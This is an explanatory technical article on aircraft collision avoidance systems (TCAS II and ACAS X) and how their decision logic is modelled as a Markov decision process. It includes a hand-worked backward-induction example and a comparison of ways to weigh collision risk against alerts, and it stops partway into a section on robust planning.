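# Aircraft Collision Avoidance as a Test Problem for Sequential Decision-Making: ACAS X and Its Simplified Models

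## Aircraft collision avoidance and the decision problem it poses

An airborne collision avoidance system is a computer on an aircraft that tracks other aircraft nearby, predicts whether any will come dangerously close, and advises the pilot to climb, descend or level off. Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried TCAS II (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), whose logic engineers wrote by hand as a long set of if-then rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table of numbers that a computer produced in advance by solving a mathematical model of two aircraft meeting. The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to model a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. Researchers in planning, formal proof and neural network verification now use simplified versions of it as test problems, often without otherwise working on aviation.

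Collisions between airliners are very rare. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the present rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours, close to a hundred times lower than in 1970, although jets now fly eight times as many hours. Light and private aircraft in the United States, most of which carry no such system, collide about once every 4 million hours. TCAS II is only one cause of the difference, since airliners also fly under closer control from the ground. (The survey's authors work at Stanford and MIT, and some of them helped to design ACAS X.)

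### The last minute before a collision

Three layers of protection keep aircraft apart. The first is planning, such as assigning odd-numbered altitudes to eastbound flights and even-numbered ones to westbound flights. In the second, air traffic controllers give instructions that keep the aircraft in their sector at least a set distance apart, and where there is no controller, pilots watch for other aircraft through the window. The third is collision avoidance, which is for cases where planning and control have both failed. It operates mostly in the final minute before a possible collision.

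The onboard system works independently of the controller and all ground equipment, so errors on the ground do not affect its advice. But this independence also means that a controller usually learns of an advisory only when the pilot reports it, and may meanwhile order the opposite manoeuvre, as happened before the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system, and the intruder is the other aircraft. TCAS II finds intruders by sending radio queries to their transponders, the devices that answer radar. It calculates an intruder's distance from the delay of the reply and reads its altitude from the content. It can estimate bearing only poorly from the direction of the reply, which is one reason it advises climbs and descents but not turns. Because it relies on these replies, TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

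Pilots get two kinds of warning. A traffic alert (TA) points out a nearby aircraft so that the crew can look for it and prepare. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction to manoeuvre, given as a range of vertical speeds, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Once the danger has passed, a voice announces "clear of conflict". In the mathematical models, COC (short for "clear of conflict") is the system's output whenever it advises no manoeuvre.

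Engineers measure how well a collision avoidance system works by counting near mid-air collisions (NMACs). An NMAC occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. These distances reflect the size of crewed aircraft, and some researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones. The definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its wings and tail. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. NMAC counts are still useful for comparing two systems if about the same fraction of NMACs would be collisions under each.

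### How TCAS II chooses its advice

Every second, TCAS II first extends both aircraft's flight paths in straight lines at their present speeds and estimates how soon the aircraft will reach their closest point. This estimate, called range tau, is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a range tau of 30 seconds. John Morrel of Bendix Aviation proposed this measure in 1956. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains its advantage with the example of a light aircraft and a military jet flying towards the same airliner. An alarm set at a fixed time gives the same warning of both, while one set at a fixed distance gives far less warning of the jet.

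Plain tau fails when one aircraft creeps up on another, because the closing speed is so low that the time left looks long even at very short range. TCAS II therefore uses a modified version,

$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r - D^2/r}{v},$$

where $r$ is the distance, $v$ the closing speed and $D$ a fixed minimum distance. When $r$ equals $D$ the result is zero, so the test always passes at distance $D$ or earlier. Take an aircraft at 8,000 feet, where $D$ is 0.55 nautical miles and the threshold for an RA is 25 seconds. If an intruder overtakes it at a relative speed of 30 knots, plain tau reaches the threshold at a distance of 0.21 nautical miles, less than 1,300 feet. Modified tau reaches it at 0.66.

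An altitude test must also pass, which requires that the two aircraft are already within a set vertical distance or that their straight-line paths will bring them to the same altitude within a set time. The thresholds grow with altitude. The table combines values from the EUROCONTROL guide and *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*, a 2011 booklet by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Ownship altitude | TA time (s) | RA time (s) | RA time to same altitude, ownship level (s) | Minimum distance for RA (nautical miles) | Vertical distance for RA (ft) | Separation the RA should achieve (ft) |
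|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 | 20 | 18 | 0.35 | 600 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 | 25 | 20 | 0.55 | 600 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 | 30 | 22 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 | 35 | 25 | 1.10 | 700 | 600 |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 | 35 | 25 | 1.10 | 800 | 700 |

Below about 1,000 feet TCAS II gives traffic alerts only.

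When both tests pass, TCAS II projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each at 1,500 feet per minute, assuming that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. It normally chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point of approach. If that direction would take the ownship through the intruder's altitude, however, it chooses the other one, provided that the other achieves the separation in the last column of the table.

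It then picks the weakest advisory that achieves the required separation. Katz and colleagues give an example in which the ownship should pass below the intruder by at least 400 feet. The four candidate advisories are to climb at no more than 500 feet per minute, not climb, descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or descend at 2,500. Limiting or stopping the climb leaves too little room, so the system advises descending at 1,500. Choosing the weakest sufficient advisory keeps aircraft close to the altitudes that controllers assigned them.

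Whether an order achieves the required separation can depend on the assumption that the pilot reacts in five seconds. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at 8,000 feet, and one receives an order to descend 25 seconds before they meet. If its pilot reacts in five seconds, it ends up about 460 feet lower, which is more than the required 350. If the pilot takes ten seconds, it descends only about 335 feet, which is not enough.

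The logic updates its advice every second. It may strengthen the advice to a climb or descent of 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it once the aircraft have enough vertical room, or reverse it if the intruder moves the wrong way. If both aircraft carry the system, the first to select a direction sends a message that prevents the other from selecting the same one. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches.

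Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS II cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and both crews followed its advice. According to the FAA booklet, TCAS II also causes a few near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that would not have occurred without it.

### Why the rules became hard to change

Straight-line projection can mislead because aircraft do not always fly straight. Suppose an airliner is cruising level at 35,000 feet while another climbs towards it at 3,000 feet per minute, with clearance to level off 1,000 feet below. This situation is routine and legal. For a level aircraft in this altitude band, the altitude test projects 25 seconds ahead, during which the climbing aircraft would gain 1,250 feet. If the two are also converging horizontally, the cruising airliner can therefore qualify for an RA while the other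 still has 250 feet to climb before levelling off. The climbing aircraft's own TCAS II projects 35 seconds ahead and can alert when the gap is 1,750 feet.

TCAS II gained rules to reduce this effect, including a delay of up to five seconds before it alerts the level aircraft. International guidance quoted by the FAA also recommends that pilots keep their vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute or less when within 2,000 feet of their assigned altitude. This helps because an aircraft climbing at that speed covers 875 feet in 35 seconds, and the gap between the two aircraft never shrinks to 875 feet. But crews then have to adapt their flying to a weakness in the software, and autopilots tend to climb faster because doing so saves fuel.

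Other unnecessary alerts occur when aircraft land side by side on parallel runways, or when pilots who can see each other pass at distances they consider safe. The FAA said in a 2024 briefing that an RA does not necessarily indicate an NMAC, or even a breach of the separation rules. A crew that gets many unnecessary alerts may begin to distrust the necessary ones. Traffic is also denser than it was in the 1990s, when the designers set their assumptions.

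Shortening the time thresholds would remove some of these alerts, but it would also give crews less time in the encounters where they need it. More selective repairs add rules, and each rule has to work with all the others. Version 7.1, for example, made two changes. The first replaced the words "adjust vertical speed, adjust", to which pilots had sometimes responded by climbing or descending faster when the advice was to slow their climb or descent. The new version says "level off, level off" and always instructs pilots to reach a vertical speed of zero. This is clearer but often stronger than the encounter requires, and the FAA expected somewhat more departures from assigned altitudes as a result. The second change dealt with two aircraft that climb or descend together while staying within 100 feet of each other vertically, a case in which version 7.0 failed to reverse its advice. When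 both aircraft carry the system, the new reversal rule applies only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest point.

These two changes required a simulation study, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009). A near-collision over Japan had exposed the reversal problem in 2001, but the standard for version 7.1 came out in 2008, and Europe required version 7.1 on all large aircraft only from December 2015. In the United States, FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) still permits versions 6.04A Enhanced and 7.0 in some airspace. Some of that delay would occur with any kind of logic, because certifying new software and refitting thousands of aircraft takes years. Hand-written rules add to the difficulty because it is hard to predict how changing one threshold will affect collisions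 and alerts everywhere else.

### The encounter as a Markov decision process

Alternatively, designers can specify what the aircraft may do and how bad each outcome would be, then have a computer work out the advice. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the problem in four parts.

- The **state** $s$ describes the encounter at one moment. For climbs and descents, ACAS X uses five variables: the altitude difference $h$, the vertical speeds of ownship and intruder, the previous advisory, and $\tau$, the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
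- The **actions** $a$ are the available advisories, including COC.
- The **transition probabilities** $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that the state one second later is $s'$. They cover the intruder's random accelerations and the pilot's uncertain delay in responding.
- The **cost** $C(s, a)$ is large for an NMAC and small for each alert, with further small costs for strengthening or reversing an advisory.

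The single countdown $\tau$ replaces all the horizontal geometry. This simplification is reasonable because climbing or descending has little effect on when the aircraft will pass each other. When the system advises turns, $\tau$ instead replaces the vertical geometry and represents the time until vertical separation is lost.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. This is why the state includes the previous advisory. Telling a pilot to descend carries a larger penalty if the last instruction was to climb, and the model could not apply that penalty without the previous advisory in the state.

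A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total cost to expect when the encounter starts in state $s$ and the system follows $\pi$ to the end. The best policy has the lowest expected cost in every state, and its value function $V^{*}$ satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^{*}(s) = \min_{a} \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \,\Big].$$

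In words, the expected cost from the current state is the immediate cost of the best action plus the average expected cost from the states it could lead to. The quantity in brackets, usually written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected cost of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterward. Many authors maximize rewards instead of minimizing costs, which changes only the signs.

$V^{*}$ appears on both sides of the equation, but the countdown lets the computer solve for it by dynamic programming, working backwards from $\tau = 0$. The values at $\tau = 0$ are known because they depend only on whether the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically. The computer uses them to calculate the values at one second to go, then uses those to calculate the values at two seconds, and so on.

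A one-step example with invented numbers shows how the system trades safety against needless alerts. Let the penalty be 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an alert, with one second left. If doing nothing (COC) leads to an NMAC with probability 0.30 and a descent already under way reduces this to 0.05, the expected penalty is 0.30 for COC and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 for "descend", so the system should alert. If the two probabilities are instead 0.002 and 0.001, the expected penalties are 0.002 and 0.011, so it should not alert. These decisions require no hand-written rule about levelling off or parallel runways. They depend on the ratio of the two penalties and on the probabilities, and if the designer gets either wrong, the resulting policy will be optimal for a problem other than the intended one.

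Working backwards also takes account of decisions still to come, which a single projection cannot do. Katz and colleagues plot the best policy for a small example with three actions: climb, descend and no advisory. When both aircraft are level at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best action is to wait, because the intruder may drift up or down and a choice made a few seconds later is more likely to be right. The plot also shows a region with no advisory very close to the collision, where no manoeuvre can help and an alert would only add a penalty.

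So far the state has been known exactly. On a real aircraft it never is. Transponders round altitude to steps of 25 or 100 feet, and 100 feet is the whole vertical limit of an NMAC. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds the probability $O(o \mid s)$ of receiving measurement $o$ when the true state is $s$. The system then keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and revises it after each action and measurement:

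$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

The sum predicts where the aircraft have moved, and the factor in front gives more weight to the states that fit the new measurement. A policy must now assign an action to every belief instead of every state, and there are infinitely many beliefs, so only small problems can be solved exactly. ACAS X approximates the solution by solving the MDP as if the state were known and averaging the resulting costs over the belief only when it chooses an advisory.

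### The ACAS X family

The FAA has funded ACAS X since 2009, and the method has produced a family of systems for different aircraft. ACAS Xa is the direct replacement for TCAS II on airliners. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added it to the international standard in November 2022, and the European Union (2025) accepts it on large aeroplanes as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1. ACAS Xo adds modes to Xa for parallel approaches and visual separation, where the ordinary logic would alert too often. ACAS Xu, standardised in December 2020, is for large drones. It advises turns as well as gentler climbs and descents, and can use radar to track aircraft that have no transponder. ACAS sXu, standardised two years later, does the same job for drones with a wingspan under 50 feet. ACAS Xr is for helicopters and other rotorcraft, and in April 2025 EUROCONTROL expected its standard to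 be ready that autumn. A possible ACAS Xp for light aircraft would only receive the positions that other aircraft broadcast, without sending queries. *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019), from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, Europe's air traffic research partnership, credits the design method with making such adaptations easier, since a new version needs a new model and new costs but no new body of rules.

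### Why researchers outside aviation took it up

Few real decision problems are as small as aircraft collision avoidance. Five variables describe a vertical encounter and seven a horizontal one, and an encounter lasts about a minute. A computer can solve the simplest versions completely, so researchers can check new approximate methods against an exact answer. Failure is also easy to define. A proof or a simulator can use the limits of 500 feet and 100 feet directly, whereas people may disagree about whether a household robot has behaved badly.

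Researchers can also compare their work with a real system. The standards documents set out the logic in full, as pseudocode for TCAS II and in the programming language Julia for ACAS X, and regulators have approved both. A group that included one of the designers of ACAS X compressed the system's tables into neural networks to save memory. These networks became one of the first applications of neural network verification, in which researchers try to prove what a network will output over a whole range of inputs. Katz and colleagues describe that early work as a catalyst for the field.

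The small state leaves out a second intruder, the ground below, and any instruction from an air traffic controller. ACAS X handles the first two with extra calculations outside the table, so a proof about the table alone does not cover those calculations.

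## A small two-aircraft encounter solved step by step

Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in *Algorithms for Decision Making*, use a stripped-down aircraft encounter as one of their standard examples. The intruder comes head-on at a constant closing speed. The system can advise a climb at 5 metres per second, a descent at 5 metres per second, or nothing. The book's appendix, *Problems*, describes the state with four variables: the ownship's altitude $h$ relative to the intruder, its vertical rate $\dot h$, the previous advisory $a_{\text{prev}}$, and the time $t_{\text{col}}$ left until a possible collision. Every second they change as follows:

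$$\begin{aligned} h &\leftarrow h + \dot h\,\Delta t \\ \dot h &\leftarrow \dot h + (\ddot h + \nu)\,\Delta t \\ a_{\text{prev}} &\leftarrow a \\ t_{\text{col}} &\leftarrow t_{\text{col}} - \Delta t \end{aligned}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is one second and $\nu$ is a random acceleration, which equals −2, 0 or 2 m/s² with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The term $\ddot h$ is the response to the advice. It moves the vertical rate towards the advised rate $a$, by at most 1 m/s each second:

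$$\ddot h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is no advisory} \\ (a-\dot h)/\Delta t & \text{if } |a-\dot h|/\Delta t < 1 \text{ m/s}^2 \\ \operatorname{sign}(a-\dot h)\times 1 \text{ m/s}^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The book prints $a/\Delta t$ in the second line. Taken literally, that would push an aircraft already climbing at 5 m/s up to 10 m/s, so the difference is presumably the intended reading.)

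The only costs are 1 for being within 50 metres of the intruder's altitude when $t_{\text{col}}$ reaches zero, and 0.01 for each change of advisory.

The model has no separate vertical speed for the intruder, so $\nu$ has to represent all the unpredictability of both aircraft. If the ownship starts level at the intruder's altitude and gets no advice, it has about a 96% chance of still being within 50 metres of that altitude after 10 seconds, but only about a 20% chance after 40. Ignoring the noise, an aircraft following a climb advisory takes about 13 seconds to gain 50 metres. The system therefore has to decide early enough for the manoeuvre to work, when most encounters would still resolve without it.

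*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) reports solving a close variant of this problem, with climbs and descents at 8 m/s, in under a minute on a single desktop processor. But the solution is a large table of numbers, and it is hard to see why any entry has the value it does. The reasons are easier to see in a smaller version of the problem that fits on a sheet of paper.

### Working backwards by hand

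Let the integer $h$ be the ownship's altitude above the intruder, measured in units of a fixed size. At each time step, $h$ changes randomly by −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A climb advisory immediately adds 1 to $h$, and a descend advisory immediately subtracts 1. Each step of alerting carries a penalty of 0.01, and ending at $h = 0$ carries a penalty of 1. Passing through $h = 0$ earlier carries no penalty because the aircraft are still far apart horizontally.

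These changes remove two of the four state variables. There is no vertical rate, and since every step of alerting costs the same, the previous advisory does not matter. Write $V_n(h)$ for the lowest expected cost with $n$ steps left. Then $V_0(0) = 1$, $V_0(h) = 0$ everywhere else, and

$$V_n(h) = \min_{a \in \{-1,0,1\}} \Big[ 0.01\,|a| + \tfrac14 V_{n-1}(h+a-1) + \tfrac12 V_{n-1}(h+a) + \tfrac14 V_{n-1}(h+a+1) \Big].$$

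This is the Bellman equation for the example. Solving it from $n = 1$ upward is called backward induction. Without the countdown, an algorithm would have to update the value of every state repeatedly until the values stopped changing.

Altitudes above and below the intruder mirror each other, so it is enough to work out $h \ge 0$. There the only useful advisory is to climb, since descending would bring the ownship closer. (At $h = 0$ the two directions are equally good.)

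**With one step left**, waiting at $h = 0$ leads to a collision if the noise is zero, so its expected cost is 0.5. Climbing leads to a collision only if the noise is −1, so its expected cost is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. At $h = 1$, the expected cost is 0.25 for waiting and 0.01 for climbing, which makes a collision impossible. At $h = 2$, no collision is possible in one step, so waiting has zero cost. Hence $V_1(0) = 0.26$, $V_1(1) = 0.01$ and $V_1(2) = 0$.

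**Two steps left.** From $h = 0$, waiting leads to −1, 0 or 1, and climbing leads to 0, 1 or 2:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{wait: } & \tfrac14(0.01) + \tfrac12(0.26) + \tfrac14(0.01) = 0.135 \\ \text{climb: } & 0.01 + \tfrac14(0.26) + \tfrac12(0.01) + \tfrac14(0) = 0.08 \end{aligned}$$

At $h = 1$, the expected cost is ¼(0.26) + ½(0.01) = 0.07 for waiting and 0.01 + ¼(0.01) = 0.0125 for climbing. At $h = 2$, the expected cost of waiting is ¼(0.01) = 0.0025, which is less than the 0.01 for an alert. So $V_2(0) = 0.08$, $V_2(1) = 0.0125$ and $V_2(2) = 0.0025$.

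**Three steps left.** The same sums now use the values for two steps. From $h = 0$:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{wait: } & \tfrac12(0.08) + \tfrac12(0.0125) = 0.04625 \\ \text{climb: } & 0.01 + \tfrac14(0.08) + \tfrac12(0.0125) + \tfrac14(0.0025) = 0.036875 \end{aligned}$$

At $h = 1$, waiting has an expected cost of ¼(0.08) + ½(0.0125) + ¼(0.0025) = 0.026875, and climbing has a lower expected cost of 0.01 + ¼(0.0125) + ½(0.0025) = 0.014375. Waiting is best at $h = 2$, with an expected cost of ¼(0.0125) + ½(0.0025) = 0.004375, and at $h = 3$, with an expected cost of ¼(0.0025) = 0.000625.

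**Four steps left.** Here the pattern changes. From $h = 0$:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{wait: } & \tfrac12(0.036875) + \tfrac12(0.014375) = 0.025625 \\ \text{climb: } & 0.01 + \tfrac14(0.036875) + \tfrac12(0.014375) + \tfrac14(0.004375) = 0.0275 \end{aligned}$$

From $h = 1$:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{wait: } & \tfrac14(0.036875) + \tfrac12(0.014375) + \tfrac14(0.004375) = 0.0175 \\ \text{climb: } & 0.01 + \tfrac14(0.014375) + \tfrac12(0.004375) + \tfrac14(0.000625) \approx 0.0159 \end{aligned}$$

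The best action is to wait at $h = 0$, where the aircraft are at the same altitude, and to alert at $h = 1$, where they are further apart.

| Steps left | $h=0$: wait / alert | $h=1$: wait / alert | $h=2$: wait / alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / **0.26** | 0.25 / **0.01** | **0** / 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.135 / **0.08** | 0.07 / **0.0125** | **0.0025** / 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0463 / **0.0369** | 0.0269 / **0.0144** | **0.0044** / 0.0106 |
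| 4 | **0.0256** / 0.0275 | 0.0175 / **0.0159** | **0.0059** / 0.0114 |

With five steps left, waiting is best at every altitude.

### Why it can pay to wait at the same altitude

The state $h = 0$ is more dangerous than $h = 1$, with an expected cost of 0.0256 compared with 0.0159. But an alert is justified only if it lowers the expected cost by more than 0.01, and at $h = 0$ the reduction is smaller than that.

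This is because a climb from $h = 0$ can help or hurt, depending on the noise. If the noise is zero, the climb takes the ownship to 1 instead of leaving it at 0, which lowers the cost by 0.036875 − 0.014375 = 0.0225. If the noise is +1, the ownship ends at 2 instead of 1, which lowers the cost by 0.01. If the noise is −1, the climb holds the ownship at 0 when it would otherwise have drifted out of the way to −1, which raises the cost by 0.0225. The average reduction is ½(0.0225) + ¼(0.01) − ¼(0.0225) = 0.0081, which is less than the cost of the alert. At $h = 1$, the climb helps for every value of the noise, and the average reduction is 0.0116.

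At equal altitude, a drift in either direction increases separation, but an early advisory can cancel it. After one step of waiting, there is an even chance that the ownship is above or below the intruder, and its position then determines which way the system should send it. If it is still at $h = 0$ with three steps left, too little time remains to wait again, so the best action is to pick a direction. Katz and colleagues show the optimal policy waiting in this region near equal altitude.

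A simpler rule would alert whenever the probability of a collision without an alert exceeds some threshold. With four steps left, that probability is 70/256, or 0.27, at $h = 0$ and 56/256, or 0.22, at $h = 1$. Any threshold low enough to trigger an alert at $h = 1$ therefore also triggers one at $h = 0$, so the rule cannot reproduce the best policy, which alerts at $h = 1$ and waits at $h = 0$.

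*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010), the MIT Lincoln Laboratory study that proposed optimising TCAS logic in this way, gives a more extreme case. Suppose alerting now leaves some chance of a collision, alerting one step later removes it entirely, and never alerting makes a collision certain. The threshold rule alerts at once, because the probability of a collision without an alert is 1. Dynamic programming accounts for the later opportunity and waits. The study also considers a rule that delays the alert while both a climb and a descent would still keep the risk below the threshold. In the hand-worked example with a threshold of 0.02, this rule does wait at $h = 0$ and alert at $h = 1$ with four steps left, but it also waits at $h = 0$ with three steps left, which is one step too long.

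In practice the gap between the rules may be small. When Kochenderfer and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters for each setting, the threshold rules performed similarly to one another, and in some regions they did better than the computed policy, which was meant to be optimal. With the lowest noise, the threshold rules could bring the conflict rate down to zero, while the computed policy never got below 0.006. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the grid used to compute the policy. Altitudes and speeds are continuous, but the computer calculates values only at selected points, here 100 feet apart in altitude, and interpolates between them. The hand-worked example avoids this error because it has only whole-number altitudes.

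### Why the policy falls silent at the last moment

In the hand-worked example, the best policy alerts at $h = 0$ until the end because the ownship responds at once. Real pilots take time to respond, so suppose instead that an advisory takes effect one step after the system issues it. With one step left at $h = 0$, waiting still has an expected cost of 0.5, but alerting has an expected cost of 0.51, because the alert adds 0.01 without changing the probability of a collision. The best policy therefore does not alert in this state, even though it is the most dangerous one.

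The larger, more realistic encounter in the 2010 study also has a region near the point of collision where the system does not alert. As in TCAS II's projections, the pilot begins a standard climb or descent five seconds after an alert. To track this delay, the state includes entries such as "climb in 4 s", which count down to the pilot's response. Together with the grid for altitude, time and two vertical speeds, these entries make 2.14 million states, which a desktop computer of the time solved within seconds. If both aircraft are level at the same altitude, gaining the 100 feet that separate a conflict from a miss takes about ten and a half seconds, including the five-second delay. Kochenderfer and colleagues call the missing alerts striking, since intuition suggests that an alerting system should be most active near a collision.

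The absence of an alert depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed delay. If the pilot in the last step of the example instead responds at once with probability $q$ and otherwise too late, alerting at $h = 0$ has an expected cost of 0.51 − 0.25$q$. This is below the 0.5 cost of not alerting whenever $q$ exceeds 0.04, so even a small chance of a quick response makes alerting the better choice. Kochenderfer and colleagues likewise expected that a random delay could extend the alerting region to the point of closest approach, and Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X models the pilot's delay as random.

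Whether the system drops an advisory that can no longer help also depends on what the alert penalty applies to. If each step of alerting adds a penalty of 0.01, dropping the advisory reduces the total. The textbook encounter penalizes only changes of advisory, so the system has no reason to withdraw a climb advisory that has come too late, though it would not issue a new one.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes VerticalCAS, a research system based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa. Its computed policy also tended to output "clear of conflict" when an NMAC was imminent and unavoidable, so for the last six seconds the system instead uses the advice that the table gives for six seconds to go. This repair is sensible if the model might be wrong about which NMACs are unavoidable, but the system no longer follows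 the optimal policy for its model.

### Three ways to write the objective

So far we have fixed the penalty for an alert at 0.01, but the mathematics does not require this value. The system's purpose can be stated in at least three ways. We write $P$ for the probability of a collision and $A$ for the expected number of alerting steps.

1. Maximise the probability of no collision, that is, minimise $P$ alone.
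2. Minimise a weighted cost $P + \lambda A$, where $\lambda$ is the cost of an alerting step.
3. Minimise $A$ while keeping $P$ at or below a cap $\delta$.

The first objective amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero. Starting from $h = 0$ with four steps left, the lowest collision probability that any policy can reach is 1/256, or 0.0039. Climbing at every step achieves this, since a collision then requires the noise to be −1 four times in a row. But a policy that stops alerting once a collision is no longer possible achieves it too, with an average of 2.36 alerting steps instead of 4. The first objective gives no reason to prefer the second policy. It would work even worse in more realistic models, where a large random movement is always possible. Almost any alert would then reduce the risk slightly, so the system would alert almost all the time.

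The weighted cost is the form that the textbook and the 2010 study both use. Solving the example again for every value of $\lambda$ gives only seven different outcomes from the same starting point:

| Cost of an alerting step ($\lambda$) | Collision probability ($P$) | Expected alerting steps ($A$) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.0068 | 0.0039 | 2.36 |
| 0.0068 to 0.025 | 0.0078 | 1.78 |
| 0.025 to 0.05 | 0.0156 | 1.47 |
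| 0.05 to 0.083 | 0.0234 | 1.31 |
| 0.083 to 0.125 | 0.0469 | 1.03 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.0781 | 0.78 |
| above 0.25 | 0.2734 | 0 |

The decision with four steps left also changes with the alert penalty. At 0.005, the system should alert at both $h = 0$ and $h = 1$. At 0.01, it should wait at $h = 0$ and alert at $h = 1$, as before, and at 0.02 it should wait at both. The pattern of waiting at $h = 0$ and alerting at $h = 1$ also appears at 0.03, but one step later, with three steps left.

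The table also gives the answer to the third question, which sets a cap on the collision probability. Suppose a regulator allows a collision probability of 0.0078 from this starting point. The policy for $\lambda = 0.01$ has exactly that probability. No other policy can match it with fewer alerts, because that policy would have a lower weighted cost, and the policy for $\lambda = 0.01$ already has the lowest possible. Kochenderfer and colleagues prove the general result that no other policy has the same alert rate as a given optimal policy and a lower conflict rate, or the same conflict rate and a lower alert rate.

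A Lagrange multiplier converts the cap into a weight. To minimise $A$ subject to $P \le \delta$, one minimises $A + \mu(P - \delta)$ for a suitable $\mu$. Dividing by $\mu$ gives, up to a constant, the weighted sum $P + \lambda A$ with $\lambda = 1/\mu$. A tighter cap means a larger $\mu$ and so a smaller weight on alerting. The weight $\lambda$ is the largest increase in collision probability worth accepting to save one alerting step. Moving from the second row of the table to the third saves 0.3125 alerting steps and adds 0.0078 to the collision probability. The policy therefore switches at $\lambda = 0.0078/0.3125 \approx 0.025$.

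The match is not perfect. A cap of 0.01 falls between two rows, so to use all of it the system would have to choose at random before each encounter, following the third-row policy 28% of the time and the second-row policy otherwise, for an average of 1.69 alerting steps. Such a system seems very unlikely to be certified, so the obvious choice is the second row, which is slightly safer than required. In a model with millions of states, the rows lie much closer together, so the difference matters less. No policy can meet a cap below 0.0039, whereas the weighted problem always has a solution.

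Designers probably find the cap easier to discuss. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that people may find relative penalties hard to think about, and suggest choosing whichever $\lambda$ produces the desired level of safety. They vary $\lambda$ from zero to one and simulate the results. With almost no penalty for alerting, up to 99% of their encounters end without a conflict, but the system alerts far too often. When the penalty is very high, the system issues no alerts, and about 80% of encounters still end without a conflict.

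Whether a policy meets the cap depends on how often encounters begin in each state, because that affects the overall collision probability. The best action in each state depends on the weight $\lambda$ and the transition probabilities, but not on these starting frequencies. If more encounters began at $h = 0$, the same policy would remain optimal for its $\lambda$ but could break the cap. All three objectives also assume that the probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 are known, which is not the case for a real intruder.

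Other quantities can replace the alert count. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues weigh collisions against departures from the flight plan, which makes sense because an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board for alerts to distract. ACAS Xa penalizes many more events than the small models do.

The 2010 study shows that an optimal policy for a small model can be far from a finished system. It tested the policy for $\lambda = 0.1$, an arbitrarily chosen value, in 500,000 simulated encounters based on recorded radar tracks, against an intruder without a collision avoidance system. The policy alerted in 13.1% of encounters, compared with 51.1% for TCAS II version 7.1. But it was less safe than TCAS, with an NMAC in 0.042% of encounters, compared with 0.017% for TCAS and 0.311% with no system. Results for a single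 value of $\lambda$ cannot show whether the optimised logic would still have alerted less often than TCAS if tuned to the same NMAC rate.

Some of the failures came from omissions in the model. In one encounter, the intruder was climbing at about 1,800 feet per minute, and the optimised logic told the ownship to descend. The intruder then began to level off, and the two aircraft came within NMAC distance. TCAS also advised a descent at first, but it strengthened the advisory as the encounter developed, and the aircraft crossed safely. The small model had no action for strengthening or reversing an advisory, so the optimised logic could not change the descent advisory after issuing it.

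## The same encounter when the intruder's behaviour is not known

The hand-worked example used exact probabilities, which nobody knows for a real intruder. Designers estimate them from recorded flights, so the estimates contain statistical error, and an individual pilot may behave differently from the average. A policy that is optimal for the estimates can do much worse if the true probabilities differ slightly. Researchers in robust planning look for policies that still work when each probability can lie anywhere within a range, and several groups have tested their algorithms on a small model of an aircraft encounter.

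### Two aircraft on a grid

In the usual version, two aircraft fly towards each other on an $N$ by $M$ grid. At each step both move forward, and each may climb, descend or hold its altitude. The algorithm controls the ownship, whose manoeuvres succeed only with some probability, while the intruder moves at random. The ownship fails if it enters a zone around the intruder and succeeds if it reaches the far side of the grid. The value of a policy is its probability of success. Manoeuvres carry no penalty, so maximising this value is the first of the three objectives in the previous section.

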